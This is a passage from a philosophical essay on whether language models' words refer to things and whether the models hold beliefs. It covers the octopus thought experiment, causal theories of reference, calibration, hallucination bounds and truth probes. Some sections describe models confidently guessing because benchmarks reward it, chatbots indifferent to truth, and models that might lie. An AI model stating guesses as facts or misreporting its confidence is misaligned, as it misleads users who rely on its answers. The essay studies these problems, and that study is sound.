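- whether states inside the network are about things;
- whether the model believes anything about those things.

A system's words can refer to things in the world without its internal states representing them, and its internal states can represent things it doesn't understand. A photocopy of a biography contains the name "Shakespeare", and Lederman and Mahowald point out that the name refers to the poet just as it does in the original. But nothing inside the photocopier is about Shakespeare. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, some neurons in the visual cortex represent edges in a scene, but those neurons don't understand or know anything about edges.

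Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term *referential grounding* for whatever connects a word or an internal state to the thing it is about. In a 2026 post about their paper, they stress that a system can have internal states with content and still have no mind. A representationalist would agree that content alone doesn't make a state a belief. Most of the arguments about text-only models concern words and internal states, so even a successful argument may not settle whether the models have beliefs.

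### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment to argue that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. Two English speakers live on neighbouring desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers both islanders itself. The octopus has never come across a coconut, so when it sends the signals for "coconut", we are supposed to feel that they mean nothing to it and that any meaning comes from the islander who reads them.

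Bender and Koller also thought the islanders would discover the octopus when one of them asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models often give plausible replies to such questions, so in their retelling the islanders never discover it. This makes the story a purer test of intuitions about meaning, because the octopus's messages are as good as a person's.

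The intuition is strong, but it is mainly about understanding. The octopus seems not to understand much, yet the word "coconut" in its messages could still refer to coconuts. If it had passed on one islander's message unchanged, the word would have referred to coconuts however little the octopus understood. Bender and Koller need a further reason why the octopus's own messages are different, and their reason is that meaning depends on what a speaker intends to communicate.

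### Do words need intentions behind them?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a definite meaning only when the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models can't have them. Their version of this reason doesn't rely on the octopus's lack of contact with coconuts.

In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment in a window, mistakes it for the flying kind of bat, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, and they naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita nevertheless said something false. This seems right, and it suggests that her intention settled what "bat" meant. It is also another case against truth-maximising charity, since an interpreter who wanted to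 make her sentence true would have understood "bat" as the bystanders did.

The intentions they require are not demanding. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and she means whichever one leads her to speak. She doesn't have to think about meaning at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why a language model can't have even these implicit intentions:

- The network encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat a text is about.
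- A network of the same design could process amino acids or the brain activity of a fish, and nothing in its vectors shows that they encode language.
- Developers train it to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about which tokens go together.

The point about "bat" is true only of the vector that enters the network. As Grindrod explains, the attention layers then replace each word's vector with new ones that reflect the surrounding words. If one of these later vectors leads the model to write about wings and another leads it to write about cricket, they do much of what Sita's two concepts do. The point about prediction is a case of the redescription fallacy. The point about amino acids is harder to answer. A set of vectors could stand for many different things, so something outside the network probably has to determine what they stand for.

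Hattiangadi and Schoubye support this with another example, in which the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If the text had the same statistical patterns, the model would plausibly end up with the same weights and outputs. They conclude that a model responds to the statistics of its training text and not to what the text means. This is close to the permutation argument, except that a whole community's language is reinterpreted instead of one speaker's.

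It is less damaging to *content externalism*, the view that what someone's thoughts or words are about depends partly on her surroundings and history. An externalist expects two systems with identical insides to mean different things if they learned their words from different communities. What the model's output is about would therefore depend on whether its training text came from speakers of English or speakers of English*.

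Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who hold that a chatbot's sentences mean nothing, also have to explain how people learn so much from them. They compare the chatbot's output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to form an English sentence. On their account, we pretend that a competent speaker wrote the output, and so give it what they call *ersatz meaning*. When a user asks which mammals can fly and the chatbot outputs a sentence containing the word "bat", she should take the word to stand for the animal, because she is likely to learn more that way. Something like charity is therefore still good advice for readers on this view, but it can't show them what the chatbot's words mean, because the words have no meaning.

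### Borrowing a word

The case for meaning starts from how easily people pick up words. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) discuss a person who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call her Lucy. She reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which was actually proved by Gödel, and tells her teacher. Lucy has said something false about Peano, although she has never met him and has no true beliefs about him. She can refer to him because she picked up the name from people who used it for him.

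Mandelkern and Linzen think the same could be true of a language model. The words in its training text are more than bare shapes, because writers used them to talk about particular things. An interpreter can therefore use the history of the words, rather than maximise truth, to decide what they refer to. Maximising truth would make Lucy's "Peano" refer to Gödel, since her one belief would then be true. If we go by history, a model that learned from false articles about Iceland outputs false sentences about Iceland, because the writers were making things up about that country. With the swapped animals, history and charity give the same interpretation, because the developer put "dog" where writers had put "cat".

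This approach comes from Kripke's account of names, in which borrowing a name also depends on what the borrower intends. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you aren't talking about the emperor when you use it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that the approach therefore still requires intentions, which models lack. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention would have to be very slight, perhaps only a general intention to take part in a linguistic community. They know of no clear argument either that a model can have such an intention or that it can't.

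Kripke's condition is meant to distinguish people who continue an old use of a name from people who start a new one. A model's behaviour can show the same difference. If a user says that her aardvark is called Napoleon and asks what he eats, the model can recommend termites, and in a conversation about Waterloo it can use the same name for the emperor. Anyone who still refuses to call this an intention needs to explain what the intention is required for beyond making this distinction.

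Grindrod tries to do without intentions by adapting an account of names from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Evans distinguished *producers* of a naming practice, who deal with the named thing and can add new information about it, from *consumers*, who use the name with information that producers have supplied. Everyone today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", for example. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of every name they use, so their words refer but depend on ours to do so. If someone repairs a slow church clock, a producer has to notice the repair before any consumer can stop calling the clock slow.

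Evans thought a speaker must intend to take part in a particular name-using practice, because otherwise nothing would settle which of several people called Napoleon she meant. Grindrod suggests that what comes later in the conversation could settle this. His picture of models as pure consumers fits text-only systems better than recent agents. An agent that runs a failing test or checks a live camera finds things out for itself, and may count as a producer for those few things.

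Grindrod's other argument uses Ruth Millikan's theory that words, like organs, have functions because of their history. People keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers, and a new use of the word belongs to the same family line if this usefulness helps explain it. The ant's trail doesn't belong to a family line, since its resemblance to a sentence is a coincidence. Grindrod thinks a language model's words do belong, because in training the model becomes sensitive to why people use each word where they do. The words of a much simpler program that picks each word by looking only at the one before wouldn't belong.

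Accounts that base reference on causal history have difficulty with names that several people share. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a name used by a system refers to the main causal source of the information the system received under that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that, on this view, if most of what a model learned under the name "Muhammad" came from a famous boxer, the model refers to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score.

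This objection is good if the only history that counts is the one in the training data, but the transcript has a history too. The model got this customer's name and score from a record that somebody made about him, and that record is a much better candidate for the source of the answer. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) deals with shared names in a related way. Rhee argues that we should think of a name as having a *referential profile*, a structured set of descriptions, uses, inferences and corrections, rather than a line to one object. The context selects which parts of the profile are active, which is how a model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee accepts that a chain of use connects a word with its referent, but adds that the chain alone doesn't explain how the connection guides what a model does next.

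### States inside the network

A word in a photocopy refers to something, but its reference doesn't depend on the photocopier's internal states. To know whether a language model itself has anything like a thought about a clock, we have to consider the model's internal states.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argue that a concept's meaning lies in how it relates to other concepts, and that language models learn many of these relations from text. This *conceptual role* view works best for logical words. To mean *and* by "and", a model may only need to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and each of A and B from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic circuit can follow the same pattern, giving a high voltage only when both inputs are high, without expressing the thought that two things are true. The pattern amounts to *and* only if A and B already express propositions.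 Conceptual role also doesn't answer the permutation argument, because exchanging the objects that words refer to doesn't change how the words relate to each other.

Even so, a system that has learned these relations may need very little direct contact with things. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 some colour words with their RGB codes, the three numbers that tell a screen how to display a colour. They then asked for the codes of other colour words, and the model did well. It also managed similar tests with directions in a small grid made of text characters, even when they rotated the grid. RGB codes are still text, and lists of them are common online, but the results suggest that colour words are related in text somewhat as colours are related in the world, so a few examples can link many words to colours at once.

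Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to be about something. It must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long chain, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it because it carries this information. The second condition makes error possible. In a standard example that Grindrod uses, a frog that flicks its tongue at a speck of dirt has mistaken it for a fly, because the function of its visual system is to help it catch flies.

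For the clock, the worry is that pretraining selects a state only because it helps to predict the guide. The state's function would then be to track the guide, so a mistake in the guide wouldn't put the state in error. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer is feedback training. When people rate a model's answers partly for accuracy, training strengthens states that help it answer accurately, and the accuracy of an answer about the clock depends on the clock itself. How far feedback training rewards truth is a separate question.

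They argue more tentatively that pretraining can sometimes be enough. People can describe the same fact in many ways, so a network that keeps track of the fact can predict text more efficiently than one that memorises sentences. In the clearest example, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello developed internal states that tracked the board. They expect this mostly in restricted domains like games.

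Grindrod finds it odd that feedback training should determine whether a model has content, because when he was writing, such training was a fairly marginal addition to models that were already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in their 2026 post that this training has become increasingly central to what models can do, which weakens his objection. The objection was also somewhat misdirected from the start, because a state's function depends on why training kept it, which may have little to do with how impressive the system is.

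Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics*, has a better objection. Suppose that feedback training leaves a model unchanged because its answers were already as good as they could be. A copy made before the training would be identical to the model, yet only the model that went through the training would have states about the world. Søgaard regards this as absurd. Anyone who accepts Davidson's verdict on Swampman has already accepted a similar result, but it is a real difficulty for those of us who don't. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that referential grounding is the right thing to look for, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

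### Would cameras help?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that giving models cameras or bodies, which many people think is the obvious remedy, is neither necessary nor sufficient. It isn't necessary because a text-only model can meet both of their conditions. To show that senses aren't sufficient, an early version of their paper describes an imaginary implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. Developers use recordings from millions of people to train a network to predict the next few seconds of a recording. This network would connect the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick, but like a language model, it would only ever have dealt with data from other people's lives.

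A model that takes in images may represent only patterns of pixels, and attaching a language model to a robot adds nothing if none of the model's training depends on what the robot achieves. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more impressed by recent systems that learn from images, language and the robot's movements together. Training keeps some of these systems' internal states because those states help the robot act successfully on the things around it.

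Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the objection that a model without senses can't represent the world. They argue that language models meet key conditions of each of the main philosophical theories of representation, including causal and structural ones.

They may all be right about what makes an internal state represent a dog, but an observer can't vary what a model sees if it has no camera. Adding a camera may therefore improve our evidence about the model more than it changes what the model's states represent.

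### Libraries and new names

If a model's words refer only because ours do, the model may be a tool for passing on what people have written, like a library or a printing press. Lederman and Mahowald call this view *bibliotechnism*. It holds that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. It also implies that all their words have *derivative* meaning, which comes from words that somebody once wrote and meant.

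Language models produce new sentences, whereas a photocopier only repeats them, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that a program can produce meaningful new sentences from copied material. They imagine a program that replaces names at random. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might output "Plato was born in 1564", which is false and perhaps had never been written before, but has a meaning. The program copied every word from somewhere and reliably preserves the sentence's structure. Language models do something similar on a larger scale. They overwhelmingly produce text that an English speaker could understand, and they would produce gibberish if they were trained on it. A program that picked words at random might occasionally produce a grammatical sentence too, but Lederman and Mahowald think this sentence would mean no more than one the wind had blown into the sand.

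New names are harder for bibliotechnism to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and give some facts. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody in the training data had used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which nobody could have named earlier because they didn't exist.

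A defender of the library view has to identify a person whose intentions give the new name its meaning, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities.

| Whose intentions? | Lederman and Mahowald's objection |
|---|---|
| The people who gave feedback in training | Models without feedback training can probably do the task too. |
| The developers | Two teams could build the same model for different purposes, and it would be odd if only one team's model produced meaningful names. |
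| The user | A program that generates random prompts could produce the same request by chance. |
| The reader | If a frog's croak happened to sound like "rain" and reliably came before rain, we could learn from it, but it wouldn't be an English word. |

The old words around the new name might instead determine what it refers to. "Marion Starlight" would then refer to whoever fits the description. But most of the description also fits Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and died on the same day as Robespierre. If the name refers to Robespierre, something besides the description must determine that.

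We can test whether anything had already determined which man the name "Marion Starlight" referred to. We could stop the model just after the description, ask who Marion Starlight is, and repeat this a hundred times from exactly the same point. If it outputs "Robespierre" every time, that is some evidence that the choice was already in place. If it outputs "Saint-Just" in forty cases, the name probably didn't refer to either man until somebody asked.

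Lederman and Mahowald point out that the puzzle disappears if models have their own intentions, as an interpretationist may hold, because the model could then have intended the name to refer to Robespierre. This argument goes from belief to reference, instead of the other way round. The puzzle also comes up in more ordinary cases now that agents write software. An agent may create a file, call it "prices_fixed", and open it again twenty steps later. Nobody had used the name for that file before, and it is hard to explain what the agent does next without supposing that the name refers to the file.

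### Five positions and a sixth

Søgaard sorts the debate by asking whether language models have *inferential semantics* (how words relate to each other) and *referential semantics* (how words relate to things). He finds five positions in the literature. The table adds Grindrod, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye, where they seem to fit.

| Position | Held by |
|---|---|
| Models have neither kind of semantics. | Bender and Koller; Hattiangadi and Schoubye |
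| They have inferential semantics only. | Piantadosi and Hill |
| They also have reference, because their internal structure matches the structure of the world. | Søgaard, in earlier work |
| They also have reference, because they belong to chains of communication. | Mandelkern and Linzen; Cappelen and Dever; Lederman and Mahowald; Grindrod |
| They have inferential semantics, but only chatbots with feedback training have reference. | Coelho Mollo and Millière |

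Two of these entries need qualification. Lederman and Mahowald defend a view about written text, not about what a model understands. Coelho Mollo and Millière now allow that pretraining alone may sometimes be enough.

Søgaard argues for a sixth position, that models have both kinds of semantics and get reference from structure as well as from chains. He thinks structure is the more natural explanation for colour words, and chains for proper names. This division is sensible because orange has a definite place between red and yellow, so we can tell a lot from the pattern of a model's colour words about which colours they stand for. No similar pattern picks out one church clock among thousands that look alike, so to identify the clock we need to know where the words came from.

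### Following an answer back to its sources

In a conversation, the user can't see where the model's words came from, but developers and researchers can sometimes find out. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's open models for passages that match parts of an answer word for word. If it finds "four minutes slow" in the county guide, the guide could have been the source. But a match doesn't show that the guide caused the answer, and the tool would miss a source that put the same fact in different words.

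*Influence functions* address causes more directly. They estimate how an answer's probability would change if a given document had counted for slightly more in training. For an answer y and a document z, the estimate is

influence(z, y) ≈ ∇ log P(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ log P(z).

The two gradients are the changes in the weights that would make the answer and the document more probable. H describes how much a change in each direction would worsen the model's predictions of the rest of the training data. The influence is large when making the document more probable would also make the answer more probable. If the county guide has a large influence on the answer about the clock, the guide probably helped cause that answer. If the influence is spread over hundreds of passages about other old clocks, the answer was probably a guess that happened to be right.

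The method is only approximate, and for well-known facts it may not single out any source. Thousands of documents contain the fact that Paris is in France, so removing one would hardly affect the model's answer. The same is true of people, few of whom could say who taught them where Paris is.

A developer with a small model could also run the experiment instead of estimating its result. She could change the guide to "six minutes fast", retrain the model, and see whether its answer changes. This is like the test with the mechanical mouse, except that the cause she varies is a sentence in the training data.

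Davidson would say that the observer has only traced the model's answer to the guide. In triangulation, that would be like stopping at the child's nerve signals instead of going on to the table. A training document is usually more accessible than a nerve signal, because the observer can read it. But to know whether the model's answer is about the clock, she also has to find out how the writer came to write the sentence in the guide. She can ask him, and she can look at the clock herself.

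Tracing a model's words to their sources therefore recovers some of the evidence missing from a typed conversation. It is much better evidence of what the words are about than of what the model believes, because a model can reproduce a sentence without taking it to be true. Tracing can also show that a correct answer had little to do with its subject. If "four minutes slow" came from a detective novel whose author had never visited the town, the answer may be right about the clock even though none of its sources had seen the clock.

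## Evidence from training: must a believer be aimed at truth?

Suppose a detective novelist writes that the church clock in a town he has never visited is four minutes slow, and by luck he is right. He doesn't believe it, because he made it up, and his sentence would have been no worse if the clock had kept time. A friend of his who wrote the same thing in the county guide did believe it, and would have been mistaken if the clock had been on time. Many philosophers think that part of what makes something a belief is that it is supposed to be true.

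The requirement that a believer be aimed at truth is a condition on the believer, whereas truth-maximising charity is a rule for the interpreter, and we can accept either without the other. A man who gets his opinions from horoscopes may have mostly false beliefs, but each of them still ought to be true. A novelist could fill a book with sentences that all happened to be true without believing any of them. So even if an interpreter needn't interpret a system so that most of its beliefs are true, the system may have no beliefs unless truth governs some of its states. The obvious place to look for evidence of this in a language model is its training.

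### What "aims" could mean

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "belief aims at truth" in 1973. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, he meant three things by it: we assess beliefs as true or false, to believe something is to believe that it is true, and someone who says "I believe it's raining" makes a qualified claim that it is raining.

Later philosophers wanted a single feature that sets belief apart from other attitudes. Shah and Velleman point out in *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005) that we also regard something as true, in a sense, when we assume or imagine it. But an assumption made for the sake of argument can serve its purpose even if it is false. According to the lecture handout *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), David Velleman proposes that to believe something is to regard it as true with the aim of doing so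 only if it is true.

This aim could be a *goal* that the believer has in mind. That doesn't fit people very well, since nobody sets out to form the belief that there is a mug on the desk. David Owens also objects that someone who guesses has the goal of getting the right answer too, so having that goal isn't enough to distinguish a belief from a guess. We can weigh the goal against others when we guess, and decide that a prize makes a guess worthwhile. But if you offer someone a large reward for believing that it isn't sunny today, she can't form the belief just to get it.

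The aim could instead be a *function*, meaning that part of the believer has the job of making sure the believer accepts only truths. Velleman allows that natural selection, education or training could have given that part its job. Or the aim could be a *norm* that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. The norm can apply even to someone who breaks it. But before we criticise a state inside a network for being false, we have to know that the norm applies to that state, and the most promising way to find out is to ask what training selected the state to do.

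The handout describes some difficulties for Velleman, which it credits to Rosen. Creatures in a world that sprang into existence fifteen years ago would surely have beliefs, though nothing designed their minds to find the truth. They are in the same position as Swampman. We may also have evolved to overestimate our own popularity. Velleman replies that a false belief about one's popularity is still a belief, provided truth-seeking mechanisms help govern it. If so, a model that developers trained partly to please its users could also have beliefs.

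Glüer and Wikforss favour an account of belief based on everything a belief does, including its role in reasoning. On a view like this, a model's training can be evidence of what its states are likely to do, but a state counts as a belief because of what it does now. This seems the safer way to use facts about training, because it doesn't commit us to denying that Swampman has beliefs.

### States that ought to be true

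Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, think that whether a model can have beliefs depends on how it was trained. They grant that states inside a network may represent the world, and ask whether any of these states are beliefs. If you falsely believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, your belief is defective just because it is false, even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen, whereas merely imagining that you are the head chef would not be defective for that reason. So they look for states that would be defective simply because they were false.

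Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model with only pretraining has no such states. Pretraining adjusts the network to match the training text, so a state does what it is supposed to do if it helps the network match that text. The network may well build a model of the world in order to predict text. But if a simple, false picture of the world predicted the text better than a true one, the false picture would be the right one for the network to have. They call such a network *arational*, meaning that, like a toaster, it can't be irrational because the norms of rational belief don't apply to it.

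Developers can give a model's states the further job of being true, and Hofweber and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

- Raters can reward truthful answers.
- Developers can connect the model to a camera, so that its states respond to what is in front of it.
- Developers can pretrain the model on text that they selected for being true. It isn't enough if the text is true by luck.

On this view, assistants may well have beliefs even though the base models they came from have none. Hofweber and colleagues admit to a doubt about the raters, who can reward only what they believe to be true. If the raters share a mistaken belief about a mushroom, for example, training will favour that belief.

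Once a system's states ought to be true, they also ought to be consistent, because Paris can't both be in France and not be in France. A model that only has to match its training text is under no such requirement, since the text contains plenty of contradictions. Hofweber and colleagues extend this to credences, which they define by asking the model "Is it the case that p?" If as(p) is the total probability of replies that assent, and ds(p) that of replies that dissent, then

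cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

For example, if a model puts 0.6 on replies like "yes" and "indeed", 0.2 on replies like "no", and the rest on evasive replies, its credence in p is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Suppose the same method gives it a credence of 0.55 in not-p. The two credences add up to 1.3, which breaks the laws of probability. We can see what is wrong with this by using the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared distances between the credences and the truth values, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0, so that lower scores are better.

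| Credence in p | Credence in not-p | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.365 | 0.765 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.720 |

The credences in the second row are more accurate whatever the facts are. James Joyce proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that are more accurate in this way. So if a system's credences ought to be accurate, they ought to obey those laws. This doesn't show whether any model's credences do obey them.

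This definition is one way to address the "bridging problem" of getting from token probabilities to credences. But it measures only how the model would answer, and Hofweber and colleagues concede that it won't work for a model that can lie.

### Tracking truth in order to predict text

Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model can't have beliefs. In his examples, a good model continues "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". The first answer states a fact about the world, the second a fact about a novel, and the third is just the next words of a rhyme, but in each case the model is finding a likely continuation. Shanahan concluded that its internal mechanisms, whatever they are, can't in themselves be sensitive to truth. He added in a note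 that feedback training only slightly alters the model.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this confuses what a system is for with how it works, which is the redescription fallacy again. An investor who cares only about profit still has beliefs about companies, because those beliefs help her make money. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make the same point about evolution. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, yet it has produced people who track the truth at least some of the time.

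Suppose a text contains the words "The sum of 4,817 and 2,956 is". If no other text mentions this sum, a network that can add will predict the next tokens better than one that can't. On a page of old sayings, though, the best continuation of "Lightning never strikes the same place" is "twice", which makes the sentence false. A network that has to predict both texts would benefit from keeping track of the facts and of which writers depart from them. Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether a given network does this as a largely empirical question, because false beliefs, or no beliefs, sometimes serve a creature better.

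Their reply also weakens Hofweber and colleagues' argument. A frog that flicks its tongue at a speck of dirt has made a mistake, even though its visual system evolved only because it helped frogs reproduce. Similarly, if training kept a state because tracking some fact helped with prediction, the state may be defective whenever it is false. Hofweber and colleagues could fairly ask for evidence that training kept the state for this reason, but then we would have to examine particular states, so we couldn't rule out belief in every base model at once.

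Other critics say that chatbots are bullshitters, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of people who don't care whether what they say is true. They argue that ChatGPT either has no intentions, and so doesn't intend to tell the truth, or gets its intentions from its design, which is to produce convincing text. The first option proves very little, because a rock doesn't intend to tell the truth either. The second depends on what developers actually reward, which has changed a good deal. Even if the critics are right, a student who bluffs his way through an essay on a book he hasn't read still has many beliefs, including some about how carefully his teacher reads. A speaker's indifference to truth is a good reason not to infer his beliefs from his assertions, but it doesn't show that he has no beliefs.

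### How true text can lead to false answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. An interpreter can't interpret these answers as true, and she would gain nothing by ascribing three conflicting beliefs about the date to the model.

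Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining leads to errors like these even if every sentence in the training text is true. They compare generating true answers with the apparently easier task of classifying a given answer as valid or not. Let V be the set of valid replies and E the set of plausible errors, and let err be the total probability that the model gives to errors. We can turn the model into a classifier by counting a reply as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. We then test the classifier on a mixture in which half the replies come from the training text and half are random errors. If err_c is the proportion it gets wrong, then

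err ≥ 2·err_c − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the training text that passes the threshold and the share of the model's own output that does. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

The proof is short:

1. Since the test is half and half, 2·err_c is the share of the training text that falls below the threshold plus the share of all errors that lie above it.
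2. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|. So the share of errors above it is no more than the total probability that the model gives to those errors.
3. The share of the training text below the threshold is at most δ more than the share of the model's own output below it. That output consists of the remaining errors and of valid replies with a probability of at most 1/|E| each, or |V|/|E| altogether.
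4. Adding these up, 2·err_c is at most err + |V|/|E| + δ.

A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is only about 0.005. If the classifier is wrong 30 per cent of the time and δ is 0.01, the model's error rate must be at least 2 × 0.3 − 0.005 − 0.01, or about 58 per cent. The earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a rule of thumb for facts that follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to be wrong about at least 20 per cent of birthdays.

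These errors are not good evidence of false beliefs. Suppose a base model has learned nothing about someone's birthday and gives every date roughly the same probability. Those probabilities reflect its evidence quite well. A false statement appears only when a program picks one of the dates and prints it.

### Marks for guessing

Later training could teach a model to output "I don't know" in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gives only partial credit. They compare the models to students taking an exam where a blank scores the same as a wrong answer.

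Suppose that an answer has probability p of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing has an expected score of p and abstaining scores 0, so it always pays to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of guessing is then

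p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is above 0 only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points.

| Chance of being right | Guessing, no penalty | Guessing, 3-point penalty | Abstaining, either scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

Under the first scheme, the best policy is to give the most probable answer every time. This training still favours a model that can tell which answers are probable, so it doesn't remove the pressure to track truth. But it makes the model's answers much worse evidence of what it believes, because the model states firm beliefs and wild guesses in the same words.

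An interpreter can try to separate the two by stating the penalty for a mistake in her question and varying it. Suppose the model still answers "Canberra" when a mistake loses 9 points, but stops offering a birthday as soon as a mistake loses 1. We would expect this if it firmly believed its answer about the capital and was only guessing the birthday. If it keeps offering birthdays however large the penalty, she should give its other confident answers less weight too.

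### Checkable answers and calibration

Developers now also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The reward then depends much less on opinion, which largely answers Hofweber and colleagues' doubt about raters, at least in these subjects. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models receive such a word as a few tokens (D, EEP, SEE and K, for instance) rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, spelled the word out, checked each letter and correctly answered 1. R1 is easier to credit with a belief about the spelling because it reached its answer by going through the letters.

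Checkable rewards have limits as evidence, though. The checker usually gives full marks for a right answer and nothing otherwise, so it also rewards lucky guesses. Tests can miss a fault, in which case training rewards faulty code. And no program can check most of what people ask about, including church clocks.

Reinforcement learning can also affect *calibration*. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80 per cent of the days to which she gives an 80 per cent chance of rain. OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. These results concern one older model and one kind of question, so we can't infer from them how current training affects calibration in general. Calibration also isn't enough to show that a model knows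 anything, since a model that gave each of four options a probability of 0.25 on every question would be perfectly calibrated.

Still, the GPT-4 results are awkward for Hofweber and colleagues, who deny beliefs to base models. The base model's probabilities matched the truth better than the finished assistant's. Hofweber and colleagues also calculate an assistant's credences from its next-token probabilities, which reinforcement learning seems to have distorted. They can reply that a state may match the truth without having the function of matching it. But to measure how strongly the assistant believes a claim, an interpreter will need something better than its probability of answering "yes".

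One possibility is to train the model to state its confidence. With people, we can pay for forecasts according to their Brier score, so that they earn most by reporting their real credences. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that this doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and might not care about it. But a developer can use the same score as a reward in training. Suppose that a model gives an answer along with a confidence q, and that the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared distance between q and that mark. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

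p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². So the model does best if it picks the answer most likely to be right and reports that likelihood accurately. A model trained successfully in this way might still output "3 July" when asked for Kalai's birthday, but with a confidence of about 0.3 per cent, and nobody would take it to believe that he was born on that day.

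## Evidence from inside the model: truth as the test of a belief-like state

When a model outputs "3 July" as someone's birthday, its developers can record every activation that led to the answer, change a few of them, and run the network again from the same point, which nobody can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) thought this access made up for how little observable behavior a language model has. They proposed looking for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model outputs.

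### How a probe works

Researchers usually look for such a state with a *probe*, a small separate model that they train to read some feature from a language model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan whether someone believes the claim she is thinking about. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a simple kind of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 32 layers:

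1. They take 1,594 statements like "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true, and label each one true or false.
2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at its last token after a given layer. This gives a list h of 4,096 numbers.
3. They train the probe on 70 per cent of the statements. Training sets a list of weights w, one for each activation, in the formula P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)). Here μ is the average of h over the training statements, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.
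4. They test the probe on the other 30 per cent. It has access only to the activations, never to the sentence.

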